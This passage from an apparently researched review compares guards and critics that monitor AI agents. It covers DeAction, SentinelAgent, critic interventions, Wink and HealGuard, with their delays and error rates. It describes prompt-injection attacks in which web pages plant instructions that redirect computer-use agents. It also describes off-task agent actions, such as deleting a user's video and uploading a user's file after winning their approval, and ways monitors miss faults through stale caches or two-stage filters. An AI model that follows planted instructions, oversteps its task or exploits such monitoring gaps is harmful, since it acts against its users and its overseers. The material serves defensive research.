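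For the recorded test, Ning and colleagues built MisActBench, a set of 2,264 actions from 558 runs. Human annotators judged 1,000 of them off task, and more than half of these came from successful attacks. Agents rarely make harmful mistakes without an attacker, so the researchers created more examples by inserting unwanted steps into normal runs. In one of these runs, the agent extracts the subtitles from a video as the user asked and then deletes the video.

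DeAction's results depended on the model it ran on. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, it caught 77% of the off-task actions and, judging by its precision and recall, wrongly flagged about 7% of the acceptable ones. With the faster GPT-5.1 Instant, it caught 86% but flagged about 25% of the acceptable actions. DeAction detected attacks better than mistakes, catching 90% of the actions that followed planted instructions, 74% of the harmful mistakes and 68% of the irrelevant actions.

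The live tests used GPT-5.1 Instant. Ning and colleagues ran three agents on 50 tasks from RedTeamCUA, where web pages contained malicious instructions, and on ordinary tasks from a benchmark called OSWorld:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded: no guard → DeAction | User's task completed under attack: no guard → DeAction | Ordinary tasks completed: no guard → DeAction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
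| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

Successful attacks fell by at least 90% for all three agents, which also completed more of their users' tasks under attack. The evidence on ordinary tasks is weaker because Ning and colleagues took the no-guard scores from a public leaderboard, so differences of a few points may come from different test conditions.

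They also tried other defences with OpenCUA-72B. One, adapted from a method called PromptArmor, warned the agent about a planted instruction and then let it proceed. Attacks succeeded in 26% of tasks with this defence, 32% with no defence and 2% with DeAction. With InferAct, another guard that returns faulty actions, the agent completed 70% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 60% with DeAction, but 22% of attacks succeeded.

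Across the live tests, DeAction flagged 16% of the agents' steps. In 78% of these cases, the agent then proposed an action that the guard accepted, usually on the first retry. The guard was judging actions that followed its own advice, so this figure is not quite a success rate for the corrections.

DeAction also flagged 16% of the steps in the ordinary tasks, which had no attacker. Given its false positive rate on MisActBench, many of these were probably false alarms. Yet the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Retries may explain this, since an agent whose step is wrongly flagged can often find another acceptable way to continue, whereas a plain block might have ended the task.

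### SentinelAgent: alert, rewrite or negotiate

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guard that can raise an alert, rewrite a message or negotiate with the agent at fault. The guard represents a team of agents as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and their messages and tool calls as edges. Language models judge the nodes and edges, and the guard compares whole paths through the graph with a library of known attack paths. If a path looks suspicious but no single node or edge on it seems faulty, a security employee decides.

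The design describes alerts in the most detail. For a single fault, the alert identifies the agent or tool responsible. For a fault that involves several agents, it traces the path back to its origin and recommends changes, such as narrower permissions. He and colleagues tried the guard on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft. It detected the attacks in both, but these demonstrations covered only detection, so they offer no evidence that rewriting or negotiation works. The paper lists negotiation as future work.

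SentinelAgent collects its records through queues that do not make the agents wait. A guard can raise an alert from these records, but it needs an interception point to rewrite a message.

In a negotiation, unlike a retry, the guard could change its own verdict. With the £53 refund, the guard would ask why the amount is above the order price, and the billing agent would answer that it includes postage. The guard could then look up the postage and withdraw its objection. It should not accept the explanation without a record, because an agent that is wrong about £480 may give an equally convincing one.

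People can accept a bad explanation too. In one run that He and colleagues recorded, an agent told the user that a script would connect to a remote server and asked them to confirm that the script was safe. The user answered "yes", and the script uploaded one of the user's files to that server.

### When to block and when to repair

The best response depends on whether the shop can reverse the action, how certain the guard is, whether a trusted reference supplies the right answer, and what a delay would cost. For the shop, that could lead to these choices:

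| What the guard finds | Response | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A £480 refund on a £48 order | Return with a reason, then ask a person | The record exposes the error, but the agent may know of other costs. |
| A missing order number that the return form supplies | Rewrite and check again | A trusted record contains the exact value. |
| A refund for an order that the shop has already refunded in full | Block | No acceptable version exists. |
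| A £480 gift card, which no rule covers | Hold and ask a person | The guard is unsure, and the customer may spend the card at once. |
| A clumsy sentence in an internal note | Warn and proceed | The harm is small and easy to put right. |

Reversibility matters most when later work builds on the action. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small fixed checks on agents whose success depended on the final state of a database. A forbidden change could make a task impossible to complete, so blocking it sometimes raised task success as well as preventing the violation. Undoing a step is easiest before it has had any effect. While the £480 refund is still a message, the software can discard it and restore the billing agent's earlier state, but after the payment the shop can only ask for the money back.

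A rough calculation can combine the guard's certainty with the costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is right, *L* the loss if the faulty action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of holding it, including staff time and the customer's wait. Holding the action is worthwhile if

*pL* > *c*.

In the earlier example with invented counts, 40 of 59 alarms were right, so *p* is about 0.68. The £480 refund would overpay the customer by £432, an expected loss of about £293, so a £4 check by an employee is worth it. The £53 refund would overpay by £5, an expected loss of about £3.40. That is less than the check costs, so a warning would be cheaper. But this calculation treats each refund separately, and an agent that overpays every customer by £5 deserves attention sooner than the figure for one refund suggests.

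Delay can also make a verdict out of date. Zheng and colleagues tested guards that check a record and then change it in a separate step. When the researchers forced another change between the two steps, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same share as without any check. Checking the conditions in the same database operation as the write reduced this to zero for the conditions the guard covered. When the other changes were timed randomly, the separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the gap between the steps was so short. Waiting for a person to respond can lengthen that gap to hours.

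An approval should therefore apply only to the situation the person assessed. In Sankar and colleagues' design, a user's confirmation is valid once, for one exact action and one state of the records. If an employee is still considering the agent's request when a colleague refunds the £48 by phone, the employee's approval no longer counts, and the guard has to check the refund again.

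## Do corrections rescue more work than they ruin?

A guard that sends work back can rescue a task that was about to fail, but it can also ruin one that was going well, for example by causing a billing agent to cut a correct £53 refund to £48. Counting only rescues makes any guard look useful, so a fair test runs the same tasks with and without the guard and counts both the tasks it rescued and the tasks it ruined.

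### When do corrections pay off?

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, turned this count into a formula. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the guard. The recovery rate *r* is the share of those failures that become successes with the guard, and the disruption rate *d* is the share of successes that become failures. The success rate then changes by

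*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

The first term is the gain from rescues and the second is the loss from disruptions. The guard helps only if the gain is larger, which means that

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

A useful guard can become harmful when the agents improve. Suppose a guard rescues half of the shop's failing refunds and ruins a tenth of the good ones. It breaks even when the agents fail about 17% of tasks (0.1/0.6). If they fail 20 tasks in 100, the guard rescues 10 and ruins 8. If the shop then switches to a better model that fails only 10 in 100, the same guard rescues 5 and ruins 9.

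Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the three rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a guard on. They ran a 50-task pilot with the model Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent failed 89.3% of the tasks. The guard rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes, so the break-even rate was 82%. The formula gives

0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 ≈ 0.047,

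a gain of 4.7 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best gain was 2.8 points. The pilot got the direction right but not the size, which is unsurprising because the agent succeeded only about five times in each pass through the 50 tasks.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The guard in these tests was a critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that predicts whether a run will fail. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled by how its run ended. The critic intervened when it estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, up to three times per task.

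The critic predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the critic gives a random step from a failing run a higher risk score than a random step from a successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The critic had two ways to intervene. With rollback, the software undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. With a warning, the action stood, and the agent received a message saying that it might lead to failure and asking it to reconsider. Neither told the agent what was wrong. The table gives success rates, using the better of two versions of the critic for each kind of intervention:

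| Benchmark | Agent's model | No critic | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 36.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 27.8% | 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
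| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

HotPotQA contains questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA contains research tasks for general assistants. The critic did not raise any model's success rate on either benchmark. MiniMax-M2.1 had the largest drop, from 64.0% to at most 38.5% on HotPotQA. The critic helped a little on ALFWorld, where the agents failed more than four fifths of the tasks. Rollback beat the warning in seven of the nine rows, but the choice between them usually mattered much less than the choice of agent.

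To find out how much a better critic could achieve, Vasudev and colleagues worked out what would happen if it intervened only on tasks that the agent was going to fail. The paper's text gives this ceiling variously as 4 to 8, 3 to 8 and 1 to 3 points. Its results for HotPotQA give 7.7, 4.7 and 4.0 points for the three models. Since a perfect critic causes no disruptions, these figures are the gains from rescues alone, and subtracting them from the overall change gives the losses. For one version of rollback, this works out as follows:

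| Agent's model | Success, no critic | Gain from rescues | Loss from disruptions | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | +7.7 points | −10.0 points | 54.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | +4.7 points | −6.3 points | 68.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | +4.0 points | −29.5 points | 38.5% |

Even perfect prediction would have gained less than 8 points, because the agents recovered from only 11% to 18% of their failures when the critic intervened. (The paper also pools counts from HotPotQA and GAIA, which show 61 rescues and 62 losses for MiniMax-M2.1. Those counts can't be right if the model's success fell by 25 points or more on both benchmarks.)

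According to Vasudev and colleagues, all the losses began with an intervention in the agent's first two steps, on a task that it would otherwise have solved at once. In one example, Qwen3-8B immediately identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic objected, so the agent started searching. The critic objected to the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA tasks that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. The researchers therefore advise against intervening before the third step.

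A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can do so much harm partly because AUROC measures only how well the critic ranks steps by risk. A critic can rank steps well and still raise far too many alarms. In one pass through 100 HotPotQA questions, the critic intervened three or more times on 78, although Qwen3-8B alone failed only 42. It must therefore have interrupted at least 36 tasks that the agent would have solved alone.

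Raising the alarm threshold did not solve the problem, as Qwen3-8B did at least 3 points worse with the critic than without it at every setting from 0.4 to 0.9. The success rate was 57.0% with no intervention, 51.0% with the critic, and 49.0% with random interventions at the same frequency as the critic's. Most of the harm on this benchmark seems to have come from interrupting the agent at all.

A larger critic did not predict failure any better. Vasudev and colleagues trained four versions with 14 billion parameters, and the best had an AUROC of 0.927. They attribute the lack of improvement to the limited variety of the training data. However, they did not let the larger critics intervene. A critic that only outputs a probability also makes little use of a large model's ability to explain what is wrong.

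An alternative is to leave the agent alone until it finishes. Always choosing the better of two complete runs would raise success on HotPotQA by 6.7 to 11.0 points, more than a perfect critic would, but nothing can choose that reliably. When the researchers used their critic to choose between a successful and a failed run, it was right in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen3-8B. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested a more practical version, in which an agent that finishes with low confidence starts the task again. With a similar number of steps, this gave higher accuracy than interrupting the agent midway, for both models and all three benchmarks tried. Restarting suits answering questions better than making payments, because the first run may already have sent a refund.

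### A guard that ruined almost nothing

Naik and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with their guard, which returns faulty tool calls to the agent for up to two retries. Before each tool call, the guard checks for missing or invalid values, for required tools that the agent has skipped, and for redundant or irrelevant calls. Their benchmark has 580 scenarios in six areas, including customer service, email and finance, with scripted tool replies.

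For Claude Opus 4.5 running in the LlamaIndex framework, the counts were:

| | Failed with guard | Succeeded with guard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed without guard | 121 | 30 | 151 |
| Succeeded without guard | 2 | 427 | 429 |

Here *p* is 26%, *r* is 19.9% and *d* is 0.5%. The guard produced a net gain of 28 tasks out of 580, or 4.8 points. At these rates, the break-even failure rate is about 2%, so almost any agent in use today would benefit. A chart in the same paper implies a larger gain of 5.7 points for this model, perhaps because it averages the six areas without weighting them by size.

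The recovery rate is only slightly higher than the 11% to 18% that Vasudev and colleagues found on HotPotQA. Disruption differed much more: it was 0.5% here, compared with 9% to 46% in their study. The main question is therefore why this guard did so little damage.

Part of the answer may be that the benchmark favored the guard. Naik and colleagues removed scenarios that had more than one correct sequence of tool calls. Real tasks often have several, and a guard may object to a good one that it did not expect. The researchers also designed the three checks after studying how agents failed on this benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, ran the guard and graded it, so the guard and the answer key may share assumptions. Human annotators checked 60 of the grades and disagreed with four. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, which sells a platform for building agents. The 0.5% figure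 is probably a low estimate of the disruption the guard would cause elsewhere, though none of this suggests that the guard was harmful.

### Repairing planted faults

Corrections rescued much more work in an earlier experiment. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025, first released in 2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues sabotaged teams of agents and then tried to repair the damage. One team, Self-collaboration, had an analyst, a coder and a tester, all running on GPT-3.5, and had to solve 164 short programming problems.

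The researchers sabotaged the coder in two ways. They either rewrote its instructions so that it would make subtle errors, or left the coder unchanged and inserted errors into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines.

They also tried two remedies. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, looks for errors and rewrites the message if it finds any. The Challenger is an addition to each agent's instructions that lets it question the work it receives. The share of problems solved was:

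| Condition | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Coder instructed to make errors | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Errors inserted into messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

When the coder was faulty, the Inspector restored almost all of the lost performance. It did worse against errors inserted into the messages, where the Challenger beat it.

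The top row, with no sabotage, is the most relevant to an ordinary system. There, the Inspector gained 0.2 points and the Challenger lost 1.6. Sabotage raises *p* by creating failures the team can avoid, so even a guard that ruins some good work can produce a large net gain. In the unsabotaged team, the remaining failures probably came from problems that GPT-3.5 could not solve, so an Inspector running on the same model could not solve them either. The result is more useful for learning how to contain a broken agent than how to improve a sound one.

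Huang and colleagues also found that, in six teams, errors of meaning, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0, did more damage than syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language. Models detect broken syntax easily because it looks unlike the code they were trained on, and Self-collaboration also uses a compiler, which rejects such code. An error of meaning looks like normal code, so finding it requires understanding the task. The £480 refund is an error of meaning.

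Planted errors sometimes improved a team's results. In one case, an agent noticed a planted error and asked the coder to fix it, and the coder also fixed an older error that nobody had mentioned. Asking an agent to recheck its work can evidently help even when the request points to the wrong error.

### How much of a rescue is luck?

An agent may fail a task on one run and solve it on the next without help. The HotPotQA figures for choosing between two runs imply that, on a second run, Qwen3-8B would fail about 19% of the questions it solved on the first. A guard that did nothing would therefore appear to rescue some tasks and ruin others. These chance differences cancel out on average in the overall change in success, but they inflate both *r* and *d*.

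Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, removed most of this luck by splitting each run into two copies at the moment of decision. Both copies started from the same state, and the model, Qwen3-14B, always chose its most likely next word. One copy continued undisturbed, while the other received a refresh, a correction that made the agent look at its surroundings again. The tasks came from ALFWorld, and in some runs the researchers replaced the agent's current view with the one from two steps earlier.

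In 106 tasks, an immediate refresh had these effects:

| What the agent had been shown | Tasks rescued | Tasks ruined |
|---|---|---|
| The current view | 2 | 6 |
| An outdated view | 17 | 10 |

A refresh only gives the agent accurate information, but it ruined more tasks than it rescued when nothing was wrong, and it ruined 10 even when the agent's information was out of date. Neither overall change is clearly different from zero in a sample this size, but the refresh did cause the individual changes, because the two copies were otherwise identical.

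In a further test, the software performed the refresh but hid the result from the agent. This still rescued eight of the ten tasks that a full refresh had rescued, apparently because the interruption itself changed what the agent did next.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that detecting a problem is different from predicting that an intervention will solve it. Their program estimates the chance of success with and without a refresh and intervenes only if the refresh looks worthwhile. Across 300 test runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and ruining 2. An ordinary anomaly detector that intervened about as often rescued 6 and ruined none. The difference between the two results could be due to chance, so the distinction between detection and prediction makes sense in principle, but this test does not prove that it is useful in practice.

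### Correcting a second attempt

Luck is a bigger problem when a test includes only tasks that have already failed, because a second attempt at those can only do as well or better. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by including plain retries as a comparison. It used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent has to follow company policy and make the right changes to a database. An agent running on Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of the 261 tasks at first, and each method then had up to three more attempts at those 123.

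In one banking task, the agent has to deposit a customer's $25 check and then close the account. It leaves out the amount, so the deposit fails and the account can't be closed. The agent then misdiagnoses the problem and repeats the same faulty call.

AgentTether handles such a failure in two stages. After the run, it links steps that share data or errors, uses two anomaly detectors to find suspicious steps, and has a language model trace the failure to its cause. The agent receives the resulting advice at the start of its next attempt. During that attempt, a guard watches for repeated calls, drift from the task, and required actions that the agent has skipped. If it finds a problem, it usually adds a reminder to the result of the agent's latest tool call.

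| Tasks repaired | Retail (26) | Airline (14) | Banking (83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with no feedback | 23 | 8 | 22 |
| Retry with feedback on the final outcome only | 22 | 9 | 17 |
| Retry with a diagnosis | 24 | 11 | 39 |
| Retry with a diagnosis and a guard | 25 | 11 | 49 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the guard. In banking, the guard rescued 13 tasks that the diagnosis alone had not repaired and lost 3 that the diagnosis alone had repaired, a net gain of 10. In retail the gain was one task, and in the airline tasks the guard rescued two and lost two. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the guard gained 4 of 86 banking tasks.

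Banking tasks are long, and agents tend to forget advice over a long run. Zhao and colleagues measured how long agents kept to the diagnosis when no guard reminded them. Five tool calls into the new attempt, 71% had not yet gone against it. That share fell below half by the thirteenth call overall, and by the eighth in banking. A guard that repeats the advice when it becomes relevant can therefore help more in banking than in a short retail task.

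Too many reminders may ruin a task instead of rescuing it. The guard intervened 11.3 times on average in the banking tasks it rescued and 29.3 times in those it lost. In the lost tasks, it kept raising objections about an action the task required, and the agent responded by making new plans instead of acting. This evidence is only suggestive, because just three tasks were lost and they may have drawn more interventions because they were already going badly.

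These figures don't measure how many tasks the guard would have ruined among the 138 that the agent solved the first time. The method also depends on someone knowing that the first attempt failed and restoring the database before the next one, which is possible in a benchmark but often not at a bank.

### Corrections in everyday coding

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections on real work at Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent. About 30% of the agent's runs contained one of the three problems it looked for: departing from the user's instructions, going round in circles, or repeatedly misusing a tool. The Wink system reads the run every few steps and, if it finds one of these problems, inserts advice into the agent's conversation. Unlike a guard that can block, it runs alongside the agent and never holds up an action.

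Wink's recovery rate was 90.9% in 5,194 runs that needed one intervention and 79.1% in 5,360 runs that needed several. A run counted as recovered if a language model read up to 15 steps after the advice and judged that the particular problem had stopped and the agent was making progress. An agent that stopped repeating itself but still wrote the wrong code could therefore count as recovered. Nanda and colleagues also observed cases in which the agent had already corrected itself by the time the advice arrived, so some agents would have recovered without help.

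A controlled experiment gives a better idea of the benefit. For 15 days, Meta split its live traffic in half and switched Wink on for one half:

| Measure | Change with Wink |
|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) |
| Text processed per session, in tokens | −5.3% |
| Times an engineer had to step in, per session | −4.2% |
| Running time per session | −4.3% (may be chance) |

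These effects are small compared with a 90% recovery rate, but they are more convincing evidence that the advice helps, because the two halves differed only in whether Wink was on. They also cover all sessions, including those where Wink had nothing to correct. The experiment did not measure how often the agents finished their tasks correctly, so it gives no value for *r* or *d* in the formula. Engineers interrupted less often, which is encouraging, since they would presumably step in more if the advice were disrupting good work.

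The researchers also read a sample of runs in which the agent had not recovered. The agent had ignored the advice in 37% of these and stopped too early in another 22%. Most of the rest involved broken tools or difficult conflicts between versions of the code.

### Why do the results disagree?

Several of these experiments allow the same calculation:

| Intervention and agent | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Break-even failure rate | Actual failure rate |
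|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with rollback, Qwen3-8B, HotPotQA | 18% | 18% | 49% | 43% |
| Critic with rollback, GLM-4.7, HotPotQA | 16% | 9% | 36% | 30% |
| Critic with rollback, MiniMax-M2.1, HotPotQA | 11% | 46% | 81% | 36% |
| Critic in the pilot, Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 12% | 56% | 82% | 89% |
| Refresh with a current view, Qwen3-14B, ALFWorld | 15% | 6% | 30% | 12% |
| Checks on tool calls, Claude Opus 4.5, scripted scenarios | 20% | 0.5% | 2% | 26% |

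Recovery rates range only from 11% to 20%, while disruption rates differ by a factor of more than 100. Some of the rates are based on only a few tasks, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The content of the feedback probably explains much of it. An agent told that a call lacks a user ID can add the ID, or resend the call if it was in fact complete. But an agent warned only that the run may fail has nothing to check, so it can't tell that the alarm is false when its answer is right. In the banking tasks, agents that received only feedback on the outcome did slightly worse than agents that received none, while a diagnosis raised the number of repairs from 22 to 39.

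Detail in a warning helps only if it is accurate. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the critic's standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. Qwen3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved without the critic, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The model had no new evidence that the warning was right, so its explanation could easily describe a fault that didn't exist.

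Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Opera*, tested the value of accuracy more directly. Their critic for coding agents writes a note that identifies one fault, cites the evidence, and says how to tell when the agent has fixed it. A second check rejects notes that the evidence does not support. The table gives the success rates of an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic:

| Benchmark | No critic | Critic, notes unchecked | Critic, notes checked |
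|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.9% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 75.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSWE | 32.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |

On Terminal-Bench, checking the notes raised the gain from 2.6 to 7.9 points. The agent already solved about two thirds of those tasks, so corrections can help an agent that usually succeeds, although the HotPotQA results might suggest otherwise.

A stronger model may also make a better guard. The critic that did so much harm had 0.6 billion parameters, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the checks on tool calls. In Mei and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained at least 12.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol as its critic on the two benchmarks where it could solve anything, but at most 2.7 points when it criticised itself. The guard does not always need to be stronger than the agent, however. Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each gained 6.2 points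 on DeepSWE by acting as their own critics. A capable agent apparently overlooks faults that it can recognise when made to check its work.

The number of interventions matters too. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a controller that was free to intervene throughout a task did so about 93% of the time, and the agent's overall score fell by 0.07. When a rule limited the same controller to intervening about 23% of the time, the score rose by 0.03 instead. Timing can matter as much. In one comparison from *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), moving a piece of advice from the third step to the fourth raised success from 17.75% to 30.88%. This is a selected example and doesn't explain why the fourth step was better, but it makes a test of a guard at only one setting hard to trust.

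Agents also differ in how they respond to correction. The same critic with the same kind of rollback lowered GLM-4.7's score on HotPotQA by 1.6 points and MiniMax-M2.1's by 25.5. Part of the difference is that adjusting the critic's probabilities cut its interventions by 71% for GLM-4.7 but only 3% for MiniMax-M2.1. Mei and colleagues found that, after receiving notes, stronger agents turned more failures into successes but also failed more tasks they would otherwise have solved. They suggest that stronger agents follow both good and bad advice more readily. An agent that ignores its guard, as some did at Meta, avoids being misled by bad advice but also misses the benefit of good advice.

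No experiment has varied these factors one at a time on the same agent and tasks, so their relative importance is uncertain. The best-supported explanation is that a guard does little damage when it objects to something the agent can verify. If so, checking a tool call's values should do less damage than predicting how a whole task will end. This explanation also fits the earlier tests of DeAction, in which agents whose steps were often flagged still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

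An operator can't take the recovery rate *r* and disruption rate *d* from any of these studies, because both depend on the agent, the guard and the work. The operator can measure them in a pilot, but 50 tasks may be too few. Suppose an agent fails 26% of its tasks, as Claude Opus 4.5 did, and the guard ruins none of the 37 that succeed. The true disruption rate could still be as high as about 8%. At that rate, and with a recovery rate of 20%, the guard would break even only if the agent failed about 28% of its tasks, so at 26% it would do slightly more harm than good. Fifty tasks would easily be enough to detect a guard as harmful as MiniMax-M2.1's critic, which would ruin about 15 of 32 successes. Showing that a less harmful guard is worth having takes several hundred tasks, and the operator has to repeat the test after changing the agent's model.

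## What does a guard cost in delay, money and false alarms?

A guard can be too slow or too expensive even if it rescues more tasks than it ruins. It delays every action it checks, most of which are fine, and each check by a language model costs money. Each false alarm also creates extra work for the agent or an employee.

### How long does a check take?

Checking fixed rules is fast. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 ms over 1,000 decisions by the Open Agent Passport. This excludes network time, so an agent that contacts the server over a network waits longer. Running the check on the agent's own machine avoids the network but took 174 ms, because it had to start a separate Python process. In He and Yu's prototype, the checks added a median of 12.4 ms.

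Small specialised models take somewhat longer. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) describes CHARM, a guard for agents that answer questions in five stages, from wording a search to writing the answer. After each stage, CHARM checks whether the output follows from the retrieved documents, how far its meaning has drifted, and whether the agent has become more confident without good reason. It intervenes if a weighted sum of the three scores is too high.

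The check against the documents took 74 ms per stage and by itself caught 61% of the errors that Mishra planted in HotPotQA questions. The full set of checks caught 93% but took 215 ms per stage, or about 1.1 seconds over five stages. Mishra points out that catching an error early can save time, because the agent stops before the later stages. But the agent then has to redo some of its work, and the checks only slow down a run without errors.

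Review by a large model is much slower. DeAction, a guard built by Ning and colleagues, spent an average of 7.2 seconds reasoning in a 28.1-second step, which made the step about a third longer than it would have been without the guard.

| Check | Delay | Delay over 100 checks | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agent Passport: fixed rules | 53 ms | 5 seconds | The server's decision, without the network |
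| CHARM: confidence gate only | 38 ms | 4 seconds | The gate, without the agent's own model |
| CHARM: all checks | 215 ms | 22 seconds | The checks, without the agent's own model |
| CHARM: fetching new documents | 320 ms | Only after an alarm | The extra search |
| DeAction: review by a large model | 7.2 seconds | 12 minutes | The guard's reasoning, averaged over easy and hard cases |

These measurements come from different machines and tasks, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between milliseconds and seconds matters in any setting.

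The price of a model's review depends heavily on how much the model reads. In DeAction, a screenshot takes more than 1,000 tokens, the units that model providers charge for, while a summary of a step takes 41. A guard that reread the whole history at every step of a 20-step task would process 190 old screenshots, or at least 190,000 tokens, compared with about 7,800 tokens if it read summaries. In Ning and colleagues' tests, the guard also gave better verdicts with summaries than with screenshots, and its delay fell from 18 to 11 seconds per step. Using a cheaper model for the summaries and the first quick check reduced the guard's cost by 65% with little loss of accuracy, but a weaker model for the full analysis made the verdicts clearly worse.

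### What faster checking gives up

A guard adds no delay if it works while the agent is busy with something else. DeAction writes its summaries this way, since it does not need them until the next check. But if the agent carries on before the guard's verdict arrives, an action may already have taken effect, as can happen with the default input checks in OpenAI's toolkit. One compromise is to let the agent continue with searches and other harmless work while actions such as payments wait for the verdict.

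Running agents in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of computing. CHARM can run a second agent beside the first, using a different model and its own reference documents. The second agent can't see the first one's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistake. This method resolved 95% of the errors it handled, compared with 88% for fetching new documents, but it doubled the amount of computing.

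A guard can save time by caching, which means storing a policy or verdict and reusing it, but the stored answer may be out of date. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that read permissions from a cache. When someone changed the policy just before an action, the guard let the forbidden action through every time. If the shop lowered its refund cap from £150 to £100, this guard would keep approving £120 refunds until the cache refreshed. Caching is safer for facts that cannot change during a task, such as the price a customer has already paid.

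A two-stage filter such as DeAction's saves the slow check for actions that the quick one cannot clear. Ning and colleagues compared three versions of DeAction on recorded actions:

| Version | Delay | Off-task actions caught | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 4.2 seconds | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Full analysis of every action | 13.1 seconds | 75.1% | 85.8% |
| Quick check, then full analysis | 11.3 seconds | 75.1% | 85.4% |

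The filter saved only 1.8 seconds here, because nearly half of the recorded actions were off task and needed the full analysis. In live runs, the quick check cleared 45% of actions in an average of 3.2 seconds. The overall average of 7.2 seconds implies that the others took about 10.5 seconds on average.

This kind of two-stage filter blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The second stage therefore removes false alarms, but it can also let through faults that the first stage caught. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's auto mode, as summarised by gu-log (2026), adding the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

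### HealGuard: catching everything by blocking when in doubt

A second stage can also block actions that the first has allowed. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*, built a guard like this for models that repair errors that would otherwise crash running programs. For example, if a program stops because a value is missing, the model can write code that supplies one so the program can continue. But the new value could later affect a sensitive operation, such as deleting a file.

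Developers give the guard, HealGuard, a list of operations to protect. It marks every value that the repair changed and checks in two stages whether a marked value could reach one of those operations. The first stage analyses the program's code before it resumes. If the result is unclear, the second stage monitors the program as it runs and blocks a protected operation unless it can establish that the operation's input does not depend on the repair.

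Tan and colleagues tested HealGuard on 342 unsafe cases and 342 safe ones:

| Stage | Unsafe cases blocked | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the code | 177 of 342 | 12 of 342 |
| Monitoring of the remaining cases | 165 of 165 | 222 of 330 |
| Both together | 342 of 342 | 234 of 342 |

The first stage alone had a false positive rate of 3.5% but missed 48% of the unsafe cases. Adding the second stage eliminated the misses but raised the false positive rate to 68.4%.

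Tan and colleagues consider this acceptable because a wrongly blocked repair usually leaves the program with the crash it would have had anyway. That argument depends on how much harm a wrong block does. A shop, for example, could not use a guard that blocked two thirds of its correct refunds. Even for crashed programs, rejecting a repair does not undo any changes the repair has already made.

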